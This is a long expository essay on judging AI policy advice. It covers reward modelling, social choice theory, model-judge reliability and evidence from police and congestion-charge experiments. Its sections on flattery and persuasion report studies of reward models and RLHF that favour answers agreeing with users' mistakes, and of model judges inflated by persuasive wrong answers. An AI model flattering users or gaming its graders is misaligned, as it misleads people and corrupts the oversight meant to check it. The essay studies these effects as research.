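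A recommendation to cap rents usually contains a forecast, an aim, and a step from that aim to a policy. Judges who disagree about the recommendation may disagree about any of these.

Researchers at Meta had to make similar distinctions when they built a test for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), they sort users' claims under seven labels. "Invalid" is for claims that evidence has refuted, and "contested" is for claims with substantial evidence or expert disagreement on both sides. Another label covers claims grounded in faith, values or moral frameworks, which the researchers do not force into "valid" or "invalid". No label is specifically for claims that are true given certain values, although much policy advice takes that form.

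### Comparing answers without a standard

People can compare two answers without knowing what a perfect one would look like. A reader who could not write a housing plan may still notice that one plan addresses an objection that the other omits.

AI developers rely heavily on this ability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and nobody has to supply a correct answer. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

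The usual method of turning choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If answers i and j have the scores s_i and s_j, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 67% (odds of two to one) for a lead of 0.69, and 73% for a lead of 1. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

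The formula assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A's lead over C must be twice 0.69, which means that A beats C by four to one. This is a fair approximation for chess players. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways the assumption fails for human preferences. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because they judge different pairs by different qualities. Different people may also want different things, in which case one scale has to represent them all.

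### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose a city can cap rents (A), build public housing (B) or pay a housing allowance (C), and three groups of equal size rank the policies:

- Present tenants want the cap most and the allowance least: A > B > C.
- People looking for a home want building most and fear that a cap would leave fewer flats to let: B > C > A.
- People who live beside the proposed building sites want anything but building: C > A > B.

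Tenants and neighbours prefer the cap to building, so the cap beats building by two to one. Tenants and home seekers prefer building to the allowance, so building beats the allowance by the same margin. But home seekers and neighbours prefer the allowance to the cap, so the allowance beats the cap by two to one. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

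No set of scores can reproduce these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, scores can match the majority's choice in every pair if and only if the majorities contain no such cycle.

A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes will still get scores. The best-fitting scores predict the right total of wins for each policy. Each policy wins two thirds of its votes against one rival and one third against the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict one half against each rival, which is the same total. So the fitted scores are all equal, and the model predicts that each policy has a 50% chance of winning a vote against either rival, although two thirds of the residents prefer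 the same policy in each pair.

The Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in every voter's ranking, produces the same result. With two points for a first place and one for a second, each policy gets three points from the three groups. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that Bradley–Terry scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count.

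Two other cities would produce exactly the same scores:

| Residents' rankings | Votes on each pair | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups: A > B > C, B > C > A, C > A > B | Two to one, in a circle | All equal |
| Two equal camps: A > B > C and C > B > A | Evenly split | All equal |
| All six possible rankings, equally common | Evenly split | All equal |

Both camps in the second row put B in the middle, so B is an obvious compromise. The third row has no such compromise. The votes on each pair are the same in both cities, so a developer who had only those votes could not tell the cities apart. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a general proof that choices between two answers cannot be used to work out what types of people made them, and that the developer needs rankings of at least three answers.

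A small change in the size of the groups can break a tie in the scores. If tenants make up 34% of the first city and the other groups 33% each, A scores slightly higher than B, and B slightly higher than C. Liu and colleagues show that a model trained hard enough on such scores tends to settle on the single top answer. It would then recommend the cap to everyone, although 66% of residents prefer the allowance to the cap.

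They compare this with Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind that doesn't use scores. Two models compete, each trying to produce answers that judges prefer to the other's. In the three-group city, the solution is to recommend each policy a third of the time. That treats the groups equally, but a resident who asks once gets one recommendation and can't tell that it was chosen at random.

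How often cycles occur is less clear. When Liu and colleagues randomly chose what share of people held each of the six possible rankings of three options, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows, but they assume that each person's ranking is random, with some options more likely than others to rank high. Political opinions are more orderly. If everyone places the policies on the same line from left to right and prefers those nearest their own position, the majorities cannot form a cycle. Cycles are most likely when people disagree about what the question is, as the tenants, home seekers and neighbours do.

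### What Arrow's theorem adds

Other ways to combine preferences have limits too, not just Bradley–Terry scoring. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no procedure for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet five conditions together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out. The procedure must accept any rankings people might hold, and it must always produce a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree. No single person may get their way on every pair regardless of the others. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two.

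Bradley–Terry scores violate the last condition. Suppose the home seekers in the three-group city move the allowance from second place to last, so that their ranking becomes B > A > C. No group has changed its mind about the cap versus building, but the two used to tie, and now the cap gets four points and building gets three. A reward model's preference between two answers can therefore depend on what people thought of a third.

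Rittel and Webber made a similar point without a proof. They wrote that no theory tells us how to find a "societally best state", and that social science had failed to uncover a social-welfare function, Arrow's term for a procedure of this kind. They also doubted that the public good is simply the sum of individual choices, and gave air pollution as a counterexample.

Arrow's theorem supports only part of this. It shows that people's rankings do not always determine what is best for them as a group, but someone who judges housing policy by a principle of justice can accept the theorem and still think that one policy is best. Some political theorists agree with William Riker that government by the will of the people is an illusion, while others reply that nobody should demand all of Arrow's conditions at once. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. If tenants face eviction and the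 neighbours only dislike scaffolding, adding up the strength of their preferences could break the tie, but Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

The theorem matters most for the claim that a policy question has an answer once the values are fixed. To find the best policy for its residents, a council needs to start from one set of values, and combining the residents' rankings may not produce one.

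### Written criteria and the people who apply them

One way around Arrow's result, mentioned in the encyclopedia entry, is to ask people for grades instead of rankings. AI developers increasingly ask for grades too, though for a different reason. The most reliable form of training rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that no program can do this for most real tasks. So developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge grades each answer against it.

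*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains models on criteria of this kind, each with a weight. A question with one correct answer is a special case whose rubric has a single criterion, "matches the correct answer". For other questions, the weights can decide the result. Suppose one housing plan scores 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.3 for fairness to those who would pay, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second plan wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If evidence counts double, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.60. Two judges who agree on every grade can therefore prefer different plans if they use different weights.

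Experts often write the criteria, but models can do it too. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model derived criteria for health questions from reference answers it had produced itself. For two of the three models tested, training on these criteria worked about as well as training on criteria written by physicians.

Models also do much of the grading. Researchers usually test these models by checking whether they agree with people as well as people agree with each other. Many report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

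*Judge's Verdict* (2025) had judges score the accuracy of answers. People agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.80, and the best models matched them. Agreement was lower in *PRBench* (2025), where judges decided whether answers to professional questions met criteria written by experts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. It reports correlations, which cannot be compared directly with kappa, so figures in the table below should be compared within each row.

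| Work | What the judges assessed | Measure | People with people | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge's Verdict* | Accuracy of answers | Kappa | 0.80 | 0.78–0.82 (best models) |
| *PRBench* | Whether answers meet experts' criteria | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether answers meet the task's requirements | Correlation | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Quality of the language | Correlation | 0.36 | 0.21 |
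| Mukherjee and colleagues | Presence of invented facts | Correlation | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the task's requirements, which judges can verify, models agreed with human raters almost as much as the raters agreed with each other. On the other two criteria, the models' agreement with the raters was only 58% and 66% of the agreement among raters, although the models agreed with each other about as much as people did. Averaging several models did not help, because the average moved towards what the models had in common and no closer to the human raters. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that agreement among model judges is evidence of agreement with people only on criteria where a comparison with human raters has confirmed it.

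They class the presence of invented facts as a subjective criterion, but an answer either contains an invented fact or doesn't. The raters disagreed because they could not always tell. Low agreement may mean that a question has no true answer, or that the raters don't know the answer.

Other papers are more favorable to model judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted models agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even on subjective matters. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts rated advice on ambiguous business decisions, and a model's ratings followed the experts' average more closely than one expert's ratings followed another's.

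That last comparison favours the model, because an average of sixteen people is a steadier target than any one of them. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared their models with the average of three raters instead of one rater at a time, the correlation on the task's requirements rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which would have put the models above the human level of 0.47. The choice of target made a larger difference in an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, where one LLM judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of the experts in only 51%.

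A second model's agreement with a grade is weaker evidence than it seems. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested model judges on factual questions. When a judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61–88% of cases, compared with 16–36% when the first judge accepted the correct answer. Models trained on a judge's verdicts also became more reluctant to answer the kinds of question on which that judge was too strict. The researchers could detect this only because they had the right answers. Housing policy has no such answer key, so a blind spot that all the judges shared would look like a consensus.

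None of these studies asked judges whether a public policy was good. *PRBench* probably comes closest, but its experts only had to say whether an answer met criteria that someone had already chosen.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

When judges disagree, most training methods reduce their verdicts to a single label or score. This can hide disagreement that a council would want to know about. For example, a policy that three groups all rate 7 out of 10 has the same average as one that two groups rate 10 and the third rates 1.

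One remedy is to predict each judge's verdict separately. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies disagreement over whether a post counts as hateful or merely offensive. It cites work arguing that the majority can be systematically wrong when a post attacks a group that makes up a minority of the raters. It also describes "jury learning", in which a system models every rater and the user decides how much weight each demographic group should have. This makes the choice of judges explicit but does not eliminate it.

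Another remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. Choices between pairs of answers are not enough to fit such a model reliably, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels of each answer's quality.

A language model can also be made to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) starts with a separate model for each community, such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights each model by its community's share of the population. The paper concedes that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also tries to give each group influence in proportion to its size.

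*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that a system can represent every view across a million conversations and still agree with each person it talks to. The paper argues that disagreement should stay visible within a single conversation, and that a model should change its position only when someone gives it a reason. In the three-group city, a tenant who asked about rents would then learn that two thirds of residents prefer an allowance to a cap, and what their reasons are.

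### Ratings that reward flattery

All of these methods rely on judges responding to the quality of an answer, but judges may also respond to how it makes them feel. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) traced how such a bias could pass from raters to the model. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the fitted scores will tend to reward agreement. Training then multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(β × its lead in score), where β measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and score 0.5 more than the answers that correct it. With β = 2, the odds of agreement rise from even to 2.7 to one, so the model agrees 73% of the time.

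To see how common such a tilt is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

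Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst when people rate the answers to their own questions. Raters who each reward agreement with their own opinion can also teach a model to support a rent cap when a tenant asks and oppose it when a landlord does, so the bias need not favour one side of a debate.

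Two later studies suggest that ratings are only part of the explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices. For each, they took how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among paid crowdworkers, 8.6 among visitors voting on the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a five-country collection designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreement with users who were right. On contested moral claims, however, the margin was 14.7 points among the crowdworkers and 19.6 among the Chatbot Arena voters, against 3.3 in the five-country collection. The preference for agreement therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

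*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because ratings can reward flattery in a model that learned it earlier from text and example answers.

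Rubrics can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading criteria based on values that seemed likely to mislead a model judge, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A small model trained on criteria that stressed these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down.

In the experiment closest to public policy, Naveed and Fain (2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*) had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, two were instructed to be more or less flattering, and one had no special instructions. On separate factual questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to prioritize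 accuracy ended up right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%.

People who talked to the accurate version gave it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The most flattering version did no better than the ordinary one. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. On a contested question, that loss of confidence may be a sign that the discussion was worth having.

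Naveed and Fain cannot say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or its tone. They also measured accuracy on one set of questions and approval on another, so they did not show that people prefer worse advice about plastics. But they showed that a developer who kept the highest-rated version would have discarded the one that best withstood pressure.

### Ratings that reward persuasion

Model judges may also reward a wrong answer for being well argued. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect solutions to math problems, and all 14 judges tested tended to give them inflated scores. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that assess images as well as text, and tested several remedies. Telling the judge to decide conservatively raised its rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having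 it answer the question itself first raised it by 13%. The effects varied between judges, and the conservative instruction made one of them slightly worse.

People's judgments can be influenced too. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of AI systems reflect their expectations more than the systems' performance.

In mathematics, researchers can measure how far persuasion distorts a judge's score because they know which solutions are wrong. They can't do this for a housing plan, which has no correct answer to compare it with. A judge may give the plan a high score for its merits or its style, and researchers can't tell which from the score. Having the judge answer first is also less useful than in mathematics, because its own housing plan is one more opinion. Debate, in which a second model attacks the plan before the judge decides, is a different remedy and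 needs separate evidence that it works.

### Expert panels and elections

A defender of AI advice could reply that people have always lived with these weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats electorates, legislatures, courts, expert panels and committees as groups with the same problem of combining their members' judgements into a coherent group judgement. Arrow's theorem applies to a city council as much as to a reward model. Candidates flatter voters, and persuasive experts win over committees. In *PRBench*, experts agreed with each other no more than most of the models agreed with the experts.

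Rittel and Webber thought that handing a decision to experts only begs the question, because experts are also political players who promote their own visions of what is good. They granted that expert judgement might make the reasons for a plan more explicit, but not that it would improve the outcome. Anyone who rejects an AI system's housing plan because its training combined conflicting preferences imperfectly should therefore be equally wary of an expert panel's plan.

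The reply is weaker on who does the judging. Voters in the three-group city know the voting rule before they vote, learn from the count how many people disagreed, and can campaign to reverse the result. A reward model combines the choices of people whom a developer recruited and instructed. Residents who receive the resulting advice usually don't learn who these raters were or how they voted. A developer could publish both, which would at least let residents find out whether any tenants were among the raters.

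## No result that settles the matter: one-shot attempts and unique cases

A council whose residents cannot agree on a housing plan could adopt one anyway and see how it turns out. This third kind of check does not require the council to trust the system's raters. Rittel and Webber thought planners could seldom rely on it, for reasons given in three of their ten properties of wicked problems.

### Why planners learn little from results

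Property 4 is that no test of a solution is immediate or final. A policy's effects continue for years and reach more people than anyone can trace. Rittel and Webber warn that later harm may outweigh all the earlier gains, in which case it would have been better not to adopt the policy. A rent cap might reduce evictions within months, while the number of flats that landlords take off the market becomes clear only ten years later.

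Rittel and Webber's fifth property of wicked problems is that every attempt counts. Nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, whereas losing a game of chess seldom matters to anyone's next game. They also give the example of an experimental curriculum, whose effects follow the pupils into their adult lives. Attempts to repair the damage are new wicked problems.

Property 7 is that each problem is essentially unique. Rittel and Webber mean that however many similarities two problems share, one further difference might matter more than all of them. A city could resemble San Francisco in its downtown and its planned subway lines, and still be wrong to copy San Francisco's subway because its residents commute differently. This property matters for nearly all policy advice from language models, because they are trained mostly on writing about other places and earlier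 years.

### The outcome nobody observes

Suppose a city hires 200 police officers, and let Y be the number of robberies in the following year. The effect of the hiring is

effect = Y(with) − Y(without).

The city can count the robberies that happened after it hired the officers, Y(with), but it can't observe how many would have happened without them, the counterfactual Y(without). A before-and-after comparison uses last year's robberies as Y(without), which is correct only if nothing else would have changed.

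If a city hires more police officers and robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,050, the hiring may look like a failure. But if robberies would have risen to 1,200 without the new officers, the hiring prevented 150. If they would have stayed at 1,000, it prevented none. The city's records are consistent with both possibilities because they only include robberies that happened.

Rittel and Webber give a similar example, in which a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and enlarges the force. Over the next few years arrests rise, and offences rise too, slightly more slowly than the gross national product. Defenders of the plan can point to the arrests as evidence of success. If they admit that crime has gone up, they can still say that it would have gone up more without the extra officers, that an unusual influx of criminals made this city an exception, or that it is too soon to tell.

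Rittel and Webber write that a scientific hypothesis fails if the conditions it specifies hold and the effect it predicts does not appear. They thought planners could not apply this rule because they had no way to run rigorous experiments and every case was essentially unique. They concluded that nobody could put a claim such as "more police reduce crime" to a "crucial test".

They call the defender's replies nonscientific, but the claim that crime would otherwise have risen more is a claim about Y(without), which is what the city needs to know. It becomes an excuse only if nobody can produce evidence for or against it. Whether anybody can is an empirical question that researchers have since spent decades studying.

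### What experiments on patrols found

Researchers cannot observe the same street both with and without extra patrols in the same month. They can draw up a list of high-crime streets and let a lottery decide which of them get the patrols. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including any influx of criminals that nobody noticed. Average crime on the other streets stands in for the missing term:

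average effect ≈ average Y on patrolled streets − average Y on the others.

Most such experiments concern hot spots policing, in which officers concentrate on the few small places where much of a city's crime occurs. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests. In 27 of the studies, a lottery decided which places received the patrols, and in the rest the places were chosen in some other way. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests.

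To find out by how much, Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, reanalysed 60 tests using a ratio:

(crime before × comparison crime after) / (crime after × comparison crime before).

The unlabelled counts come from the patrolled places. If crime there fell from 100 to 86 while the comparison places stayed at 100, the ratio would be 1.16, the average that Braga and Weisburd found. They describe this as a 16% reduction, but it means crime ended up 14% lower. Calculated the same way, the reductions they report of 12% in the randomised trials and 21% in the other studies become 11% and 17%.

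Better-designed studies often find smaller effects. In *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules*, Rossi concluded from his experience of evaluating American social programmes that the expected effect of any large one is zero. Hot spots policing has done better. But Rossi's rule is some evidence against Rittel and Webber, since evaluators could hardly have recorded so many disappointing results if defenders could always explain them away.

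A lottery does not rule out every other explanation, because patrols might just push crime round the corner. If ten robberies move from a patrolled street to a comparison street, the gap between the two streets changes by 20, even though the city's total is unchanged. Many of the studies therefore also counted crime in the surrounding area. Braga and colleagues found that crime there was more likely to fall than to rise, though they cite a recent study by Blattman and colleagues that found modest displacement.

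### What larger police forces do

Rittel and Webber's example was about the size of the police force, which is harder to study than the location of patrols. Cities often hire officers because crime is rising, so a simple comparison of police numbers and crime rates can make it look as if the police caused the crime.

In *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem using data on 242 large American cities from 1981 to 2018. One of their methods relies on federal grants for hiring officers, which began in 1994. They argue that the timing of a city's grants was largely unrelated to its crime, once they account for the city's circumstances and its decision to apply. That would make officers hired with grants nearly as informative as officers assigned by lottery.

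The second method combines two independent counts of each city's officers to correct for errors in either. It gives more precise estimates, but it does not directly account for cities that hire more officers because crime has risen. Chalfin and colleagues argue that budgets and procedures make it hard for a city to respond this way within a year.

They estimate that each additional officer prevents 0.1 homicides a year by the first method and 0.06 by the second, or one death a year for every 10 to 17 officers. Per capita, the effect is larger for Black victims than for white victims. Each officer also prevents around 18 to 24 serious crimes of all kinds.

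As police forces grew, arrests for serious crimes fell by about 1 to 1.6 per additional officer, which suggests that the officers mostly deterred crime instead of catching more criminals. Rising arrests are therefore a poor indicator of success. The arrests that rose, by 7 to 22 per additional officer, were for minor matters such as drinking offences and drug possession. Relative to population, the increase in arrests for those two offences was 2.5 to 3 times larger for Black residents.

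On these figures, a city that hires enough officers to prevent one homicide should also expect roughly 120 to 220 extra minor arrests. Residents can accept both numbers and still disagree about whether to hire. But they no longer have to choose the explanation of crime that suits them best, as Rittel and Webber thought people must, because the claim that more police reduce crime has passed several tests it could have failed.

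### Campbell's case for treating reforms as experiments

The psychologist Donald Campbell described how to carry out such tests four years before Rittel and Webber's article. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he urged governments to try out programmes, find out whether they worked, and keep or drop them accordingly. He recognised the difficulties, and his main example resembles the story of the larger police force.

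Connecticut had a record number of traffic deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with severe penalties for speeding. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the following year, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross then looked for other explanations. The weather in 1956 might have been unusually dry, or more drivers might have started to use seat belts. Researchers could check the first explanation against weather records and the second against seat belt sales.

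The fall could also have been due to chance. The death toll had always varied from year to year, and two recent rises had been larger than the fall Ribicoff was celebrating. He had also acted because 1955 was exceptionally bad, and such a year is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever the government does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Campbell thought it was probably the most common way people deceive themselves when they evaluate reforms.

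Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with four similar states. Deaths fell in those states too in 1956, but over the next three years they fell faster in Connecticut. They concluded that the crackdown had some effect, although part of the first year's drop would have happened anyway. They also found side effects. More of the drivers who had lost their licences were arrested for driving without them, and judges may have become more willing to acquit.

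Campbell's answer to explaining away is that the mere possibility of another explanation does not invalidate a result. The other explanation has to be more plausible, and better supported, than the claim that the policy worked. Under this rule, a police chief who blames an influx of criminals has to show that they came. This excludes many excuses, because people can always think of another explanation but often cannot find evidence for it.

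Campbell agreed with Rittel and Webber that a single experiment rarely settles a question. He pointed out that this is also true in physics, where scientists repeat important experiments thousands of times. He thought social scientists needed to repeat theirs even more, because a policy's effect depends on local circumstances that nobody has yet mapped. A series of imperfect tests can go much of the way toward settling a question, even though Rittel and Webber were right that no single test is decisive.

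He also suggested ways to make a reform less of a one-shot operation. When a city cannot offer a programme to everyone, a lottery is a fair way to choose who gets it and creates a comparison group at no extra cost. A city that plans to introduce a reform everywhere can do so in stages and draw lots for the order, so that the places still waiting show what happens without it. If need decides who gets help, researchers can compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who differ very little.

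Campbell worried most that officials might not want to know whether their reforms worked. He called those who had staked their careers on a reform "trapped administrators", and ironically advised them to start in the worst year and the worst district, collect letters from grateful clients, and compare people who finished a training course with those who dropped out. His serious proposal was that politicians commit to solving the problem rather than to one solution. They could promise to try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if nothing had improved.

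Economists later took up randomised trials on a large scale in poor countries. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Michael Kremer, replaced the question of how to end poverty with smaller ones, such as whether tutoring helps children who have fallen behind at school. Researchers can answer such questions by using a lottery to decide who gets the help. Because the results don't show whether schooling was the part of poverty to work on first, a government still has to choose how to formulate the problem.

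### A policy that a city could switch off

From January to July 2006, Stockholm ran a citywide trial in which it charged drivers between one and two euros each time they crossed a line around the inner city on a weekday. The charge was unpopular, and the mayor had promised not to introduce one before the next election, but the Green party had demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government.

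The charge was meant to reduce traffic across the line by 10–15%. Eliasson (2014) reports in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that traffic settled at about 22% below its 2005 level. When the trial ended, traffic rose again but stayed 5–10% below its old level, most likely because some drivers had formed new habits. The city brought the charge back in August 2007, and traffic fell again to its level during the trial.

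Stockholm switched its charge on, off and on again, so it could repeatedly observe traffic with and without the charge, though never both at the same time. Fuel prices or a weak economy could explain the fall in traffic only if their effects started, stopped and resumed on the same dates as the charge. Traffic across the charging boundary had also been steady for about 15 years, so 2005 was a reasonable guide to what 2006 would have looked like without the charge.

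Residents voted on the charge on 17 September 2006, after seven months with it and seven weeks without it. EMTA's *Stockholm votes YES to congestion charge, but…* (2006) reports that 53% voted in favour and 46% against. A poll just before the trial had found 43% in favour, and the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) attributes the change to people seeing the charge work. Eliasson's *Lessons from the Stockholm congestion charging trial* (2008) also found that opinion shifted gradually during the trial.

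That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on traffic. A poll and a vote do not reach the same people. The share of favourable newspaper articles also rose from 3% to 42%. Stockholm could compare traffic with and without the charge, but nobody knows how opinion would have changed without the trial.

The trial's traffic data also could not settle whose opinion should count. Some neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding votes, and when all the votes were combined, a majority opposed the charge. Eliasson objects that only municipalities where polls already showed opposition held a vote. He adds that people inside the line pay more on average than people outside it and save less time.

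The policy was not entirely reversible either. The charge exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels, which helped raise their share from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009. Critics then questioned whether ethanol cars were good for the environment. The city abolished the exemption in 2012, but by then drivers had bought the cars. This is the kind of repercussion Rittel and Webber had in mind, although a city can recover from it far more easily than from a badly placed freeway.

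### What a good result leaves out

A good experiment shows a city what happened, on average, to the measured outcomes in certain places over a certain period. A council that acts on the result, or an AI system that cites it, can go wrong by overlooking any of these limits.

Results in the patrol studies varied widely around the average. About a quarter of the tests that Braga and Weisburd analysed showed no benefit. In the worst result, from a 2013 study by Martinez, calls to the police from the patrolled places ended up 79% higher than expected from the comparison places. Braga and Weisburd calculate that 83% of the variation between the tests is beyond what chance would produce. Some of it must come from differences in tactics and in the crimes counted, but property 7 still seems to hold in a form that researchers can measure.

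The effect of a larger police force also varies from city to city. In the working paper that preceded their article, Chalfin and colleagues reported that cities with large Black populations did not share equally in the benefits. The University of Oregon's *Study finds largely Black cities are over- or under-policed* reports that hiring more officers in these cities disproportionately increased arrests for minor offences. An AI system that correctly quotes the national average effect to one of these cities could still give it bad advice.

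Results may not carry over even within a city. In a Philadelphia trial published in 2011, Ratcliffe and colleagues found that foot patrols reduced violent crime. In another trial there, published in 2015, Groff and colleagues tested foot patrols and two other tactics. Both trials assigned the tactics by lottery and counted violent incidents. The figures below come from Braga and Weisburd's ratios.

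| Trial | Tactic | Violent crime compared with untreated places | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratcliffe and colleagues | Foot patrol | 23% lower | No |
| Groff and colleagues | Foot patrol | 5% lower | Yes |
| Groff and colleagues | Solving local problems | 15% higher | Yes |
| Groff and colleagues | Focusing on offenders | 42% lower | No |

The second foot-patrol trial failed to repeat the success of the first, but that doesn't prove that something in Philadelphia had changed. If the true effect had been the same both times, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about a quarter of such pairs of trials. Rittel and Webber might have called the two situations essentially unique, but a trial can also fail to repeat an earlier result because it is too small.

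The patrol experiments also covered a limited number of places, and Braga and Weisburd note that the benefits may not hold up when a department tries to cover every hot spot in a city. For example, a department can borrow officers from quieter districts for a trial, but it may not have enough of those districts to staff a citywide programme.

Waiting longer reveals more of a policy's consequences but makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) found in *The Stockholm congestion charges* that the effect on traffic had grown slightly over five years, after adjusting for outside factors. That adjustment is meant to estimate what traffic would have been without the charge. Eliasson writes that detailed studies become less meaningful each year because this comparison gets harder to make, and he takes most of his figures from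 a comparison of 2005 with 2006.

Chalfin and colleagues likewise relate the number of officers in one year to crime in the next. An arrest for drug possession may damage someone's job prospects for much longer. Chalfin and colleagues mention this harm, but a study that looks only one year ahead cannot measure its full extent. Experiments do least to remove this part of property 4, because late consequences are also the hardest to attribute to the policy.

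The choice of what to measure matters too. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts rose sharply because he had also reformed record-keeping. Homicides, which are harder to leave unrecorded, hardly changed. Campbell used the case to argue for several independent measures, including some chosen by the opposition.

The patrol studies mostly measured crime. Only seven of those in Braga and colleagues' review looked at relations between the police and residents, according to a summary by the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales. They found little sign of harm. Only one study in the review weighed the costs of the patrols against their benefits, so a council would have had almost no evidence on whether the patrols were worth the money.

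### Which AI advice can be judged by its results

Of the three properties, the claim that every attempt is a one-shot operation has weakened the most. It still holds for freeways and anything else a city must build whole and cannot take down, but not for patrols, charges, timetables or training schemes, which a city can introduce in stages or withdraw. Essential uniqueness remains a warning that results vary from place to place, often by a lot, but researchers can measure the variation and sometimes explain it. There is still no final test of a policy, although some tests are good enough to act on.

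A city can therefore use results to check AI advice if it can try the advice in many places or at many times, the outcome appears soon, and people agree to judge the advice by it. Advice on which streets to patrol meets these conditions, and so does advice on whether to charge drivers, provided the council can still stop the charge. Advice on a freeway route does not, nor does advice to introduce a new curriculum in every school at once, although a council could try the curriculum in some schools first if parents accepted the risk to those pupils.

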